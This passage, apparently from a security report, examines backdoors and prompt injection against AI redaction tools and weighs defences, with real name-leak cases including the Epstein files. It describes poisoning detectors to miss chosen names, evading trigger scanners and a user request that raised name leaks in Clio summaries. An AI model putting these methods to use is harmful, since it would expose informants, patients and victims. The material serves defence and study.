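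Litigants and patients don't control the whole file. A judge may paraphrase a litigant's statement, and a doctor may summarise what a patient wrote. Few litigants or patients could also tamper with the court's or hospital's model. The attack is more plausible if an employee or supplier plants the backdoor and then writes to the organisation, or asks someone else to write.

Someone who can write part of a file might try to disguise a name in their own text. A trigger that affects the whole document could also expose names in passages that other people wrote. For example, a litigant's sentence might make the software miss a witness's name in the next paragraph.

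An attacker who can't add text to the target files could use a phrase they already contain as the trigger, such as the standard heading of a police unit that handles informants. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) tested a similar idea on search systems, using common grammatical mistakes as triggers. The researchers warn that very frequent triggers make the backdoor easier to discover.

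The same trade-off applies to redaction. Suppose a detector normally finds 99% of names, but only 5% in files with a certain heading, and that all files contain a similar number of names. Overall recall falls to about 97% if 2% of files have the heading, but only to about 98.9% if 0.1% do.

Fine-tuning on clean text may not erase a common trigger, even though the model often sees it with correct labels. In a product-review task, Shen and colleagues used "the" as a trigger, and it still worked after fine-tuning on text that contained the word 40,124 times. An ordinary number of uses did not set it off, but adding an average of 1.72 more did.

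Fine-tuning weakened some words that mattered to the task more than it weakened neutral words. Changing the model's answer took 14.8 copies of "bad" or 8.4 of "great", compared with 2.1 to 4.3 copies for three neutral words. In a name detector, words that often introduce names, such as "Mr", might therefore make poor triggers, but the experiment did not include this comparison for NER.

### When a language model does the redacting

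Organisations can also ask a general-purpose language model to redact a document. *RAT-Bench* (2026) reproduces a prompt that Anthropic published for this in 2024, with instructions to replace names, phone numbers, addresses and other personal details with "XXX", and to copy the text unchanged if it contains none.

Such a model writes a new version of the document instead of tagging each word, and it leaks a name by copying it into that version. *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning data in which each example pairs a text with its redacted version. The equivalent of a false O label would be a redacted version that still contains the name.

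Language models now compete strongly with specialised filters. On the 200 documents in *RedactionBench* (2026), leading models with access to software tools averaged 0.71, while OpenAI's Privacy Filter scored 0.58. On a subset of 48 documents, the same class of models scored 0.81 and people scored 0.77. The benchmark measures ordinary redaction, not resistance to attacks.

Some organisations won't send private files to an outside company, so they need redaction models they can run themselves. Garza and colleagues released a set of fine-tuned models for this purpose. Running a model locally keeps the documents inside the organisation, but the organisation still relies on whoever trained the model and on the site that hosts it.

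Backdoors work in language models on tasks other than name detection. In *When Backdoors Speak* (2024), researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 3-8B, an open model from Meta, to label film reviews as positive or negative. They used 500 clean examples and 50 with a trigger. The model labelled 97% of clean reviews correctly, and the attack worked on 98% of triggered ones. In another test, they added 300 triggered examples to 20,000 clean tweets. The attack worked on 96% of triggered tweets, although accuracy on clean tweets was only 85%.

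*Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024) is closer to redaction because the model has to reveal private text. The paper studies systems that look up documents for a language model to use in answering a question. The researchers trained the model to copy out those documents when a trigger word appeared. A tampered redactor would also have to copy text it should withhold, but it would still have to mask names in other files.

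These experiments show that a backdoor in a language-model redactor is plausible, but they don't measure how often it would leave a person's name in a redacted document.

### Instructions inside the document

A language model receives both its instructions and the document as text, so it can mistake a sentence in the document for an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The document's writer can do this without tampering with the model. A tagging model such as Privacy Filter does not follow written instructions, but any added words may change its scores.

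Developers know about the problem. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reproduces the prompt of a tool that removes personal details from people's questions before another model answers them. One of the prompt's rules is "Do not answer the prompt." Anthropic's 2024 redaction prompt warns that people may disguise details with extra spaces or line breaks, but it doesn't mention instructions in the text. The developers of a medical tool described in *RedactOR* (2025) kept their prompt and code private, partly to prevent attacks.

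*Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* measured the effect of such instructions on Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its Claude models. Clio tells Claude to summarise conversations without including names or other proper nouns. The researchers ran Clio's published prompts on simulated conversations in which a user asked for help rephrasing a short text containing a person's name.

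In half of the conversations, the user also asked the model to keep the name unchanged, even if it looked like a typo. This request, which an ordinary user might make, was meant for the model doing the rephrasing, not Clio. The researchers then checked whether the name appeared in Clio's summary.

Some of the names were common American first names. The others were real but unusual names that differ by one letter from the name of something else, such as Albanir, which resembles Albania. Language models often misread these unusual names. In a separate detection test, GPT-5 found 97.4% of the common names but only 72% of the unusual ones.

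| Names | In the summary without the request | In the summary with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Common first names | 7.60% | 7.58% |
| Unusual names, average of five types | 3.92% | 18.20% |
| Unusual names that resemble minerals | 11.31% | 35.42% |
| Unusual names that resemble organisations | 0.00% | 0.81% |

The request made no difference for common names. Most of the leaks of common names involved names that are also places, such as Austin and Virginia. For the unusual names, the average leak rate rose more than fourfold, though it varied widely between types. As with poisoned image classifiers, the easiest cases to attack may be those the model already handles poorly.

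This is better evidence than the backdoor experiments about redaction by language models, because the task was to keep names out of text. But a summary leaves out most of a conversation, whereas a redactor has to copy everything except the sensitive details, so a request to keep a name might have a larger or smaller effect on redaction. Anthropic has also released newer Claude models since the paper appeared at a conference in June 2026.

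Clio has a later check that might catch some of these leaks. Claude rates the privacy of Clio's group summaries from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (does not), and Clio removes those that score below 3. When the researchers applied this check to individual summaries in which the request had exposed a name, the average score was 1.36 for common names and 2.28 for unusual ones. For names that resemble minerals, it was 3.35, which is high enough to pass.

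The researchers describe how someone with access to Clio's results might use these weaknesses to look for a particular person, but they did not carry out the attack or try to find the most effective wording. An attacker could test many versions of a request on a similar model, so 18% is not an upper limit. However, the request would have to stay in the document until the software processed it, and a reviewer who read the original could notice it.

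## Whether testing and safeguards would catch the fault

Organisations usually test a name detector on documents in which people have already labelled the names, and calculate its recall, the share of those names it finds. An attack on one person barely changes recall. Suppose the test documents contain 10,000 names and the detector finds 9,800 of them, a recall of 98%. If an attacker makes it miss all five mentions of Ben Morgan, it finds 9,795 names and recall falls to 97.95%.

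Chance alone causes differences in recall almost three times as large as the drop from the attack. If misses are independent, recall typically varies by √(0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 10,000), or 0.14 percentage points, between sets of 10,000 names. Recall would not fall if the test set doesn't mention Morgan, as most would not, or if the fault needs a trigger that the test documents lack.

An organisation can also have someone read a sample of the redacted files. If the fault affects one document in 10,000, a reviewer who reads 500 random documents has about a 5% chance of seeing an affected one (1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^500). Raising that to 95% would take about 30,000 documents. The reviewer would also have to notice the name and realise that it should have been redacted.

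### Scanning a model for hidden triggers

Testers can also examine the model itself. In contests run by the TrojAI programme, research teams built scanners to tell tampered models from clean ones. The May 2021 contest used 960 NER models, according to *Selective Amnesia* (2022). The main test set had 384 models, half of which contained a planted trigger, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2021).

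The organisers planted the triggers by poisoning the training data. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (2022) explains that each trigger was a character, a word or a short phrase. Some triggers moved words from every category into one target category, while others affected only one category. Some worked anywhere in the text. Others were "local", which in NER means they worked only in one half of a sentence (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks*, 2024).

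Reese and colleagues analysed the 16 scanners, from two teams, that met a minimum standard in this contest. The scanners' mean ROC-AUC was 0.896, so an average scanner would rate a tampered model as more suspicious than a clean one about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This mean excludes the scanners that fell below the standard.

The scanners were least accurate on models with a type of trigger labelled "word1", apparently a single word. They classified only 47% of these models correctly and passed the rest as clean, compared with 90% accuracy on all other models. Accuracy was 74% for local triggers, compared with 88% for the remaining models, and 78% for single-character triggers, compared with 86% for the rest. The comparison groups appear to include the 192 clean models, so the type of trigger may not fully explain these gaps.

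Half of the models in the contest had been tampered with, but the share in real use is probably far smaller. Suppose one model in 1,000 is tampered with, and a scanner catches 90% of tampered models but flags 10% of clean ones. It would flag about 100 clean models for every tampered one. An organisation that rejected every flagged model would lose many clean ones, and one that got used to false alarms might ignore a correct warning.

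### How the scanners work

In trigger inversion, arguably the most successful method in TrojAI, a scanner takes ordinary sentences and searches for extra words that make the model tag most of the sentences wrongly. If it finds words that cause errors in nearly all the sentences, the model is suspect.

The search is difficult because a computer cannot change one word gradually into another. *Constrained Optimization* therefore starts with a mixture of all the words in the model's vocabulary and slowly narrows it to one. Each word has a score w, and its share of the mixture is

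share = e^(w/λ) ÷ (sum of e^(w/λ) over all words)

where λ is the "temperature". If there are only two words, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a share of 73% when λ is 1 and 99% when λ is 0.2. The search starts at a high temperature, where it can adjust the mixture smoothly, and then lowers it. If the narrower mixture stops producing wrong tags, the search raises the temperature again and tries another direction. On 360 NER models from the contest, this method judged 91.6% correctly and took about ten minutes per model.

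*PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, describes the scanner that ranked first in the NER contest. The scanner finds words that are likely to be part of a trigger, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to them, so it doesn't need to find the exact trigger. It needs only the model and up to 20 clean sentences for each label.

Other scanners check whether a model reacts oddly to words that are not the trigger. Lyu and colleagues insert 62,599 possible triggers into eight sentences, near the start and near the end, which makes about a million test sentences per model. Even if none of them contains the real trigger, some can push a tampered model's scores far from normal. A second model, trained on tampered and clean examples, then classifies the pattern of scores.

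*PerD* (García Soto, Chen and Koushanfar, 2022) scans for tampered models by adding a meaningless token to clean text and measuring how much the model's confidence changes. In 54 NER models from TrojAI, the token mainly disturbed the words next to it, so PerD moves it around the sentence. In a test on film-review classifiers, the scanner caught eight of ten tampered models and wrongly flagged one of ten clean ones.

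Both methods need a collection of similar models already known to be clean or tampered with. TrojAI published such collections for research, but an organisation that downloads a new redaction model is unlikely to have one for that model.

### What a scan could miss in a redaction model

The contest may not have included backdoors that make a model treat a name as background, the error that matters most for redaction because it leaves the name visible. NIST says only that the triggers cause "misclassification", which could also mean labelling a person's name as a place. Reese and colleagues break down the results by type of trigger, but not by whether a name would have stayed visible. The contest is therefore good evidence that scanners can find many backdoors in NER models, but weaker evidence that they can find those that leak names.

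The search could also miss a fault that affects only one person's name. *Constrained Optimization* looks for a trigger that changes the results for most of its sample sentences. If "Ref. 7Q" makes the software miss only Ben Morgan's name, adding it to 20 sentences about other people changes nothing, and the search finds no fault. The samples would have to include Morgan's name. None of these papers tested that kind of fault.

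An attacker who knows about the scanners can train a backdoor to avoid them. *Constrained Optimization* tested one way to do this, which was to make the trigger's effect less certain so that it would stand out less. As the effect became less certain, the scanner's accuracy on NER models fell from 90% to 55%. Half of the models had been tampered with, so 55% is close to guessing. The attack success rate also fell, from 94% to 45%, and the paper concluded that the attack was no longer effective.

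A trigger that leaves a name visible 45% of the time could be enough to defeat redaction. If a file mentions Morgan five times and each mention has an independent 45% chance of staying visible, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.55^5, or about 95%. The mentions would probably not be independent, but an attacker who needs only one of them can accept a weaker trigger than someone attacking most other systems.

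### Removing a trigger, and larger models

A trigger recovered by a scanner can help defenders repair the model. *Constrained Optimization* tested this on 20 tampered NER models by training them further on a tenth of the original training data. The recovered trigger was added to a fifth of these examples, but the labels were kept correct so that the models would learn to ignore it. The average attack success rate fell from 95.7% to 3.2%, and accuracy on clean text fell from 97.8% to 95.9%.

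If recall fell by the same 1.9 points as accuracy did, a detector used for redaction would miss 190 more names in every 10,000, which could expose more people than the attack itself. Discarding the model and starting from a clean one, if one exists, would avoid this.

Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can reduce the threat from a backdoor but cannot yet be sure of removing it completely. They also found that models can develop similar weaknesses without an attacker, by learning false shortcuts from their training data. A model's suspicious reaction to a word therefore does not prove that somebody planted a backdoor.

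They think the older methods fail on large language models because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. In TrojAI's October 2024 contest on language models that follow instructions, the scanners' ROC-AUC was below 0.6. This result matters to organisations that ask a general language model to redact their documents. The 2021 results apply more closely to detectors that tag each word.

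More recent work on language models also found triggers hard to recover. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe tests on a few hundred models with planted triggers, some of which made a model comply with harmful requests. They assumed that the defender had the model's weights and knew the behavior the attacker wanted, but did not have the training data.

Researchers looking for the planted trigger word first tried thousands of words from the models' vocabularies. For most of the models, the trigger was among the words that caused misbehavior, but so were many others, and the defender could not tell which one the attacker had chosen. Two methods that searched for effective wording never recovered the trigger. A third, which measured how sharply a word disturbed the weights involved in refusing requests, recovered it 42% of the time.

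It was much easier to see that something was wrong with the models. Their scores on one test of truthfulness changed by about −7.5 to +10 percentage points, and their safety training was easier to get around with ordinary methods. Hughes and colleagues argue that models with such crude backdoors would fail normal checks and never go into use. They also think researchers rely too much on unrealistic attacks, in which cheap fine-tuning ties one exact phrase to one exact behaviour.

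Their criticism applies to research on defences as well as attacks, since a scanner that catches crude backdoors may miss careful ones. It applies less clearly to name detectors, because a crude backdoor in an NER model does not always damage its ordinary performance. Shen and colleagues' altered BERT, for example, still performed well on clean text after fine-tuning.

Hughes and colleagues also argue that nobody can find a good backdoor without knowing what it does, because models are full of harmless triggers. For example, writing "Respond Spanish:" before a question changes the language of the answer but is not an attack. Name detectors have harmless triggers too, since adding "Street" after "Morgan" should change how "Morgan" is tagged. A defender of redaction software does know to look for a personal name left in the text, but usually doesn't know whose name it will be or which document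 it will be in.

### Checking where the model and its data come from

Users can first check that a downloaded model is the one its publisher released. The publisher calculates a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and the user recalculates it after the download and compares the two. The check takes almost no effort and can cover the tokenizer's dictionary as well as the weights. The user has to get the publisher's code directly from the publisher, because someone who copies a whole model page, as the makers of the fake Privacy Filter did, can copy or replace the code too.

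A matching checksum does not show that the publisher's own training data was clean. Reese and colleagues recommend checking sources, using ordinary computer security, and monitoring the model in use.

An organisation that fine-tunes its own detector can also screen the labels. Software can list every word that is labelled as a person in some sentences and as background in others. If "Morgan" is labelled a person 3 times and background 12 times, it will appear on the list. The list will also include "Strong" and "Will", which are ordinary words as well as names, so somebody has to read the sentences to tell which labels are wrong.

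The list would omit a name labeled only as background (O). A second detector could catch this by tagging the training text again and reporting any names it finds that are labeled O. This screening is worth doing because it also finds accidental errors, which are probably far more common than planted ones.

Screening the training data can miss poisoned examples. *SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) presents poisoned examples for text classifiers that remained effective after several filters had screened the data. In other cases, the data may be unavailable for screening because the publisher has not released it. Hughes and colleagues add that an attacker inside the organisation might delete the poisoned examples after training.

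### Swapping names in test documents

An organisation can test a detector on the names of the people it most needs to protect. A police force knows the names of its informants, and a hospital knows the names of its patients. Software can put each name into 20 or 30 test sentences and count how often the detector misses it. Testing 5,000 names this way requires at least 100,000 short sentences, which a computer can process. Nobody has to label the sentences by hand, because the software can record where it puts each name.

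A planted fault would stand out much more in this test than in overall recall. Suppose the detector normally misses 2% of names, but an attacker has made it miss Ben Morgan 90% of the time. In ten sentences containing his name, it would miss him about nine times. If misses were independent, fewer than one in a million such tests of an untampered detector would show five or more misses.

In practice, misses are not independent, since a detector may often miss a name like Guy Strong without any attack. Testing similar names helps to distinguish tampering from an ordinary weakness. If the detector finds Tom Morgan and Ben Miller in the same sentences but not Ben Morgan, tampering becomes more plausible. Whatever the cause, the organisation needs to protect Ben Morgan's name by some other means.

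Invented test sentences would not contain a trigger the testers don't know about, so the organisation should also swap names inside the real files. Suppose the detector misses "Ben Morgan" in a police report. The tester replaces his name there with one that the detector normally finds, and puts "Ben Morgan" into an unrelated report. If the detector misses Morgan in both reports but finds the replacement, his name triggers the fault. If it misses every name in the first report, something in that report triggers it. If it misses only Morgan, and only in that report, the combination of his name and that report triggers it.

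Even the last result does not prove that someone planted a trigger, because the Yellow Card model missed a full name in one report and found it in another with no attacker involved. Swapping names is therefore more useful for finding out who needs protection than for proving that someone tampered with the software. The test also creates a list of sensitive names, which the organisation has to guard as carefully as the original files.

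### A second detector

A second detector can catch names that the first one misses. The probability that both miss a name is

joint miss rate = miss rate of the first × share of those misses that the second also misses

If two checks each miss 2% of names and their errors are independent, both will miss the same name 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, of the time. In a collection of 10,000 names, adding the second check reduces the expected number left visible from 200 to 4.

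The gain disappears if both detectors come from one tampered base model. Suppose an attacker alters a version of BERT, and two companies fine-tune it into separate products. Both products may miss the same names when the same trigger appears. If the second misses every name that the first misses, the two together still miss 2% of names (0.02 × 1). Even if their ordinary errors are independent, both detectors could miss a targeted name nearly every time.

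Two detectors with different brand names may share a pre-trained model, a public dataset or the AI model that labelled their training data, so different brands are poor evidence of independence. A better pair might be a neural network and an older tool based on dictionaries and patterns. The older tool will miss more names overall, but a fault in the neural network's weights cannot affect it.

The main drawback is extra masking, because the system has to hide whatever either detector flags. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (Miranda, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much extra masking there can be. The study asked several language models to find 17 kinds of identifying detail in hospital notes, without any training on such notes. GPT-4o found 569 details, missed 310 and wrongly flagged 4,848 items. MedGemma, a medical model, found 495, missed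 384 and wrongly flagged 399.

An organisation could have a person review disagreements between the two detectors instead of masking everything. This keeps more of the text, but a reviewer who sees thousands of false alarms may start to dismiss them without reading carefully.

### Searching for names already on file

Courts, hospitals and police forces usually know who many of the people in a file are. Before releasing a redacted document, they can search it for the names in their own records. An ordinary text search has no trained model for an attacker to poison. If "Ben Morgan" is in the records and still in the document, the search will find the name even if the detector missed it.

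This search is probably the easiest strong defence against an attack on a chosen person, and it would also catch many accidental misses. It should cover first names and surnames separately, and it should run on the final document as well as the original in case a later step restores a name.

However, the list has gaps. A simple search misses nicknames, initials and spelling errors, and a looser search that allows for them produces more false alarms. For example, searching for "Will" would flag the verb in almost every document. Many people named in a file may not be in the records, such as a neighbour whom a patient mentions or a friend whom a witness names. Police may deliberately keep an informant's name out of the main case system, so finding it would require access to a more secret list.

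The search moves some of the risk from the model to the list. An insider who can remove a name from the list could defeat the check, although a log of changes would make the removal easier to trace than one altered weight among the model's 1.5 billion. A public-records office that receives millions of emails may have no useful list to start from, and would then have to depend more on other safeguards.

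### Human review

A person who reads the whole document can find a missed name without knowing how the fault works. Miranda and colleagues call manual work the gold standard for de-identification, but it is slow. Two annotators needed more than 47 hours, or nearly half an hour per note, to remove identifying details from 102 hospital notes totaling about 107,000 words.

At that pace, and assuming 300 words a page, the 13,089 pages in HHS's pilot would take about 1,700 hours. Checking a document that software has already redacted should be faster than starting from the original, but the reader still has to read all the remaining text.

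People also miss names. Hartman and colleagues cited an average recall of 81% for manual de-identification. If a detector missed 2% of names and reviewers caught 81% of those, 0.38% of all names would remain. This assumes that reviewers find the names the detector missed as easily as other names, which may not be true of unusual names or names that look like ordinary words.

A reviewer might catch a planted miss more easily than an accidental one, since the attacker may have chosen an ordinary name that is easy to recognize. A reviewer who spots one of five mentions of Morgan can also search for the other four, but might still mistake him for an official and leave his name in.

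Organisations can't read every file with equal care, so it makes sense to concentrate on those where a leak would do most harm. If an archive has 200 files about protected witnesses, reading all of them is more likely to find an attack on a witness than reading 200 files chosen at random from the whole archive. A random sample is still useful for estimating the rate of ordinary errors.

### Surrogates that disguise leftover names

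Replacing the names the software finds with invented ones, called surrogates, can make a missed name harder to recognise, because the real name looks like another invention. Researchers call this hiding in plain sight. If a document has 49 invented names and one real one, a reader who picks a name at random has a 2% chance of picking the real one. If the software covered the other 49 names with black boxes instead, the real name would be the only one visible.

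Replacing names with invented ones works best against a reader who wants any real name, and poorly against someone who planted a fault to find Ben Morgan, because that person only has to search for his name. "Ben Morgan" might appear by chance as an invented name, but this will be rare if the software draws from hundreds of thousands of combinations. A match would therefore be strong evidence for an attacker who already suspects him.

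The operator could create more doubt by using real people's names as surrogates in unrelated files. But if Morgan's name appears at random in a report about an informant, a gang might attack him for something he never did. Using names that belong to nobody in the area would be safer for strangers, but it wouldn't protect a known target.

Inconsistent replacements can also reveal the real name. Suppose the software changes "Ben Morgan" to "Tom Reed" in four places and misses a fifth. A careful reader may notice that Reed and Morgan have the same job and address, and work out which name is invented. To avoid this, the software has to track each person through the document, but it can track only the mentions it detects.

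Surrogates also add invented facts to the text. A replacement name may suggest a different sex or ethnic background, which could mislead a researcher. Surrogates suit medical research better than court judgments or public records, where readers may think an invented name belongs to a real person.

### Adding noise to the text

Some methods change words throughout the document, so they can remove a name that no detector has found. They draw on differential privacy, which in its standard definition means that changing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more noise and stronger privacy. The factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10, which is hardly a limit.

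Miranda and colleagues tested two such methods on the 102 Dutch notes. One turns each word into a vector, adds random noise to the vector and substitutes the word nearest to the result. "Morgan" might become another surname, but "fever" might also become "cough". The other method draws a replacement at random from a list of related words. They used values of ε from 8 to 1,024 and acknowledge that the formal guarantee fades above 10.

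They measured usefulness by training a model on the altered notes and testing whether it could recognise drugs and disorders in the originals, and how the two were related, for example when a drug had caused the disorder. The table gives the F1 scores. Rows with noise show the best result at any ε.

| Treatment of the notes | Drugs and disorders | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Masking by an NER model | 0.70 | 0.29 |
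| Masking by a language model | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Noise alone, first method | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Noise alone, second method | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Language-model masking, then first method | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Language-model masking, then second method | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Noise alone made the notes much less useful, and at weak settings it still left many private details in place. With the second method, total leakage reached more than 70%. Masking the notes with a language model before adding noise protected privacy better, and only these combinations kept leakage below 10%. Most of the remaining leaks were indirect details rather than names, birth dates or phone numbers.

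Miranda and colleagues also conclude that masking first makes the noisy notes more useful, but their detailed scores support this only at some settings. At an ε of 1,024, for example, the second method scored 0.48 for drugs and disorders without masking and 0.19 after masking. The dataset is small, so some of these differences may be due to chance. No combination produced notes nearly as useful as those a language model had masked without added noise.

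The advantage of noise against a tampered detector is that it applies to every word, whether or not the detector recognises a name. Miranda and colleagues did not test a tampered detector, and weak noise might leave the chosen name unchanged. Strong noise could hide the name, but would ruin a court judgment or police report that people need to read. The method is more plausible for research datasets where approximate wording is acceptable, though the Dutch results suggest that even these would become much less useful.

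## What happens to people whose names are left in, and who is answerable

In January 2026 the US Justice Department published millions of pages of records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and left many of his victims' names in them. There is no evidence that anyone tampered with redaction software to cause this, but the release is the clearest recent example of how a missed name can harm the person named.

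### Survivors' names in the Epstein files

Congress passed the Epstein Files Transparency Act in November 2025. The act requires the Attorney General, with few exceptions, to publish the Justice Department's unclassified Epstein records in a searchable, downloadable database, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) in a lawsuit over the files. The department also had to redact anything that could identify victims, Roll Call reported. It released a limited number of files by the December 19, 2025 deadline and over three million more pages on January 30, 2026.

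Two days later, lawyers for the survivors asked two federal judges to order the department to take its site down. They had found thousands of redaction failures affecting nearly 100 survivors. One email listed 32 underage victims with only one name redacted, according to ABC57's *Epstein victims’ lawyers ask judges to force takedown of released files*, and FBI interview forms showed victims' full names. Another document showed a minor's name 20 times. In a letter quoted by News Channel Nebraska, the lawyers told the judges that after they reported it, the department redacted three of the mentions and left the other 17 visible.

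These figures come from the lawyers. The Wall Street Journal independently counted at least 43 victims' names, a count the House Oversight Democrats cited in a letter to the Attorney General. The files also exposed email addresses and nude photos that showed the faces of potential victims, according to the Associated Press' *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files* (2026). Victims reported death threats after the release, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Epstein files latest* (2026).

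The department withdrew several thousand documents and media files. It told the judges that the causes included "technical or human error" (Hill, 2026, *Epstein files*). It also said 500 reviewers had worked on the pages (OPB, 2026, *Powerful people, random redactions*). In their earlier request to the judges, the survivors' lawyers had said the department had known for months which victims' names it had agreed to redact (Roll Call). An ordinary text search for those names would probably have caught many of the failures before publication.

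Some names leaked in pieces. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a victim's first name might appear in one document and her last name in another. The Department of Justice had told its reviewers to judge each document separately when deciding whether the Act covered it. That instruction was not about names, but a reviewer who sees one document at a time cannot know that another contains the rest of a name.

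The FBI also exposed its own staff. It processed 594,365 files in one 15-day period, or about 40,000 a day, according to Raw Story's *FBI security scare as it reveals own staff 'inadvertently' named* (2026), which drew on emails the FBI published in November. By February 3 an FBI official had found 75 documents that had to be taken down. A week later the official told staff that a bot was searching the Justice Department's site for the names of employees and contractors. The FBI then invited them to a briefing on protecting their personal information.

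In November, the Republican-led House Oversight Committee criticised the "deficient redactions" and presumed that the department had failed because it reviewed the files too fast. The Associated Press' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026) reports that the committee also described excessive redactions and claims that they concealed the names of alleged co-conspirators. One survivor told NPR that the failures felt intentional, and House Democrats asked whether officials had meant to punish victims. Those suspicions concern officials' decisions, and nobody has presented evidence of an attack on a redaction model.

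### Whether AI did the redacting

Katie Phang, a podcast host, is suing the department over records it withheld or redacted. On November 20, Phang (2026) wrote that the acting Attorney General had admitted that the department "used AI software to redact & withhold documents".

The department's disclosure seems narrower. It said in a declaration that its reviewers used Everlaw, a platform for reviewing legal documents. Everlaw offers generative AI tools, but it is unclear whether the reviewers used them, according to Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026). Phang also pointed to instructions for applying redactions in batches, which a reviewer can do without AI.

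The Department of Justice approved a privacy assessment of the Everlaw platform three weeks before the January release. The summary in *Privacy Impact Assessment for the DOJ Everlaw Platform* (2026) describes an AI assistant that extracts text, faces, locations and keywords so that users can search and organise their files. The assistant could help a reviewer find names, but the summary does not mention automatic redaction.

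Other accounts add little. In *DOJ AI Tools Lead Epstein Files Redactions*, Keough (2025) cites unnamed federal prosecutors who said the department had searched the documents with different AI tools, but that was a month before the main release. Raw Story's *Buried detail in Trump DOJ’s Epstein declaration renders it 'worthless'* (2026) reports that the lawyer Michael Popok thinks officials probably used Everlaw to translate foreign-language files. He also dismissed the declaration, saying the official who made it had not sworn it under penalty of perjury, although Raw Story had earlier called it sworn.

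The public evidence therefore does not support blaming a name detector for the leaks, let alone a poisoned one. The published pages alone can't show whether a model missed a name or a person removed the redaction. If a model did suggest some of the redactions, investigators would need the version the department used and a record of which suggestions reviewers accepted to find out.

### A clinic, an asylum list and a court case

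In 2015 the London HIV clinic 56 Dean Street emailed a newsletter to 781 people and left every address visible to all of them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said 730 of the addresses contained the person's full name, and it fined the clinic's hospital trust £180,000. The email contained no medical notes, but a name on the list was enough to suggest, not always correctly, that the person had HIV.

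US Immigration and Customs Enforcement made a similar mistake in November 2022, when it posted a file on its website that named more than 6,000 people in its custody. They had sought protection because they feared persecution or torture in their home countries. The file also gave their nationalities and dates of birth, and it stayed online for about five hours. One danger was that their own governments might see it.

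In both leaks, people sent or posted the wrong thing without using redaction software. Software can also find the right text and still fail to remove it. In *Yeates v Swire Shipping*, an Australian case from August 2026, a man representing himself could read hidden text in redacted documents from the other side. Gardner (2026), in *Dangers of digital redaction in the age of AI*, presents the case as a warning to lawyers. The dispute was over confidential legal advice, but a name under a black box would leak the same way if software covered the text without deleting it.

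### Why one missed name reveals so much

A missed name connects a person to everything the document says about them. Suppose a hospital replaces "Ben Morgan" with "Patient 41" throughout a file but leaves his surname in one place, as "Patient 41 (Morgan)". The reader then knows that every diagnosis, family quarrel and drug test under "Patient 41" is his, even though every other mention of his name was correctly redacted.

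Researchers often need a patient's name replaced with the same code in many files so that they can follow him over time. If the software misses his name in one file, he can be identified in all of them. If it leaves his name in 1% of files, and misses are independent, the chance that his name remains in at least one of 40 files is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. Using a new code in each file would limit the damage but make the files much less useful for studying how an illness develops.

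### Why a leak is hard to undo

Taking a document off a website does not remove copies people have already downloaded. The Epstein files were especially easy to copy because the law required a downloadable database.

Search engines can spread a name further, since a stranger who searches for it may find a document they would never have opened otherwise. In March 2026, a woman who says Epstein abused her filed a proposed class action against the US government and Google for failing to protect victims' identities (Bloomberg Government, *Epstein Survivor Sues US, Google Over Release of Personal Data*, 2026). Even if a search engine removes a result, the document may stay online and other search engines may still list it.

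Names are harder still to remove once a developer has trained a language model on them. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 378,035 notes that still contained identifying details, from 26,948 patients of small American medical practices. They then gave the model some facts about a patient and asked it to write a clinical note.

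When given public facts about a patient, such as age, job and marital status, the model copied almost no text. It copied far more when given the patient's name, date of birth, latest visit date, doctor and clinic, which a receptionist or a relative might know. In 95.9% of those attempts, it copied passages of at least 30 tokens from that patient's notes, on average from 2.81 different notes.

It also revealed diagnoses. For each of six sensitive conditions, Ronaghi and colleagues compared 200 patients whose notes were in the training data with 200 similar patients whose notes were not, to separate memorization from good guessing. For patients in the training data, the AUROC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV (0.5 is chance).

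The 95.9% figure overstates the harm, since 36% of the copied tokens were standard phrases such as "negative for chest pain". The researchers also chose only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, to measure the worst case. They supplied the name together with other details, so the result does not show how much a name alone would reveal. But it does show that deleting the original notes later would not be enough, because the model would keep what it had learned from them. The surest remedy would be to retrain it without those notes.

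### Whose names the software misses more often

Name detectors miss some groups' names more often than others. *Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022) tested three ready-made tools by putting names associated with different groups into the same customer-service messages. All three had significantly different error rates for different groups. The highest rates were for names associated with Black people and with Asian and Pacific Islander people. An open-source tool had smaller gaps than the commercial ones.

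Xiao, Lim and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test on medical text in *In the Name of Fairness*. They filled 100 clinical templates with names from 16 sets, which differed in gender, race, popularity and the decade when the names were popular. Most of the nine de-identification methods had significant performance gaps on most of these features. Names that are also ordinary words caused some of the errors. Further training on clinical text with more varied names reduced the gaps, which suggests that the gaps come partly from the training data.

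In *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location*, Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues (2020) tested general NER models on 139 years of American baby names. The models failed to recognise a larger share of women's names than men's as people. Some of the errors labelled a woman's name as a place, which a redaction tool may mask anyway, so the gap between women's and men's names left visible may be smaller.

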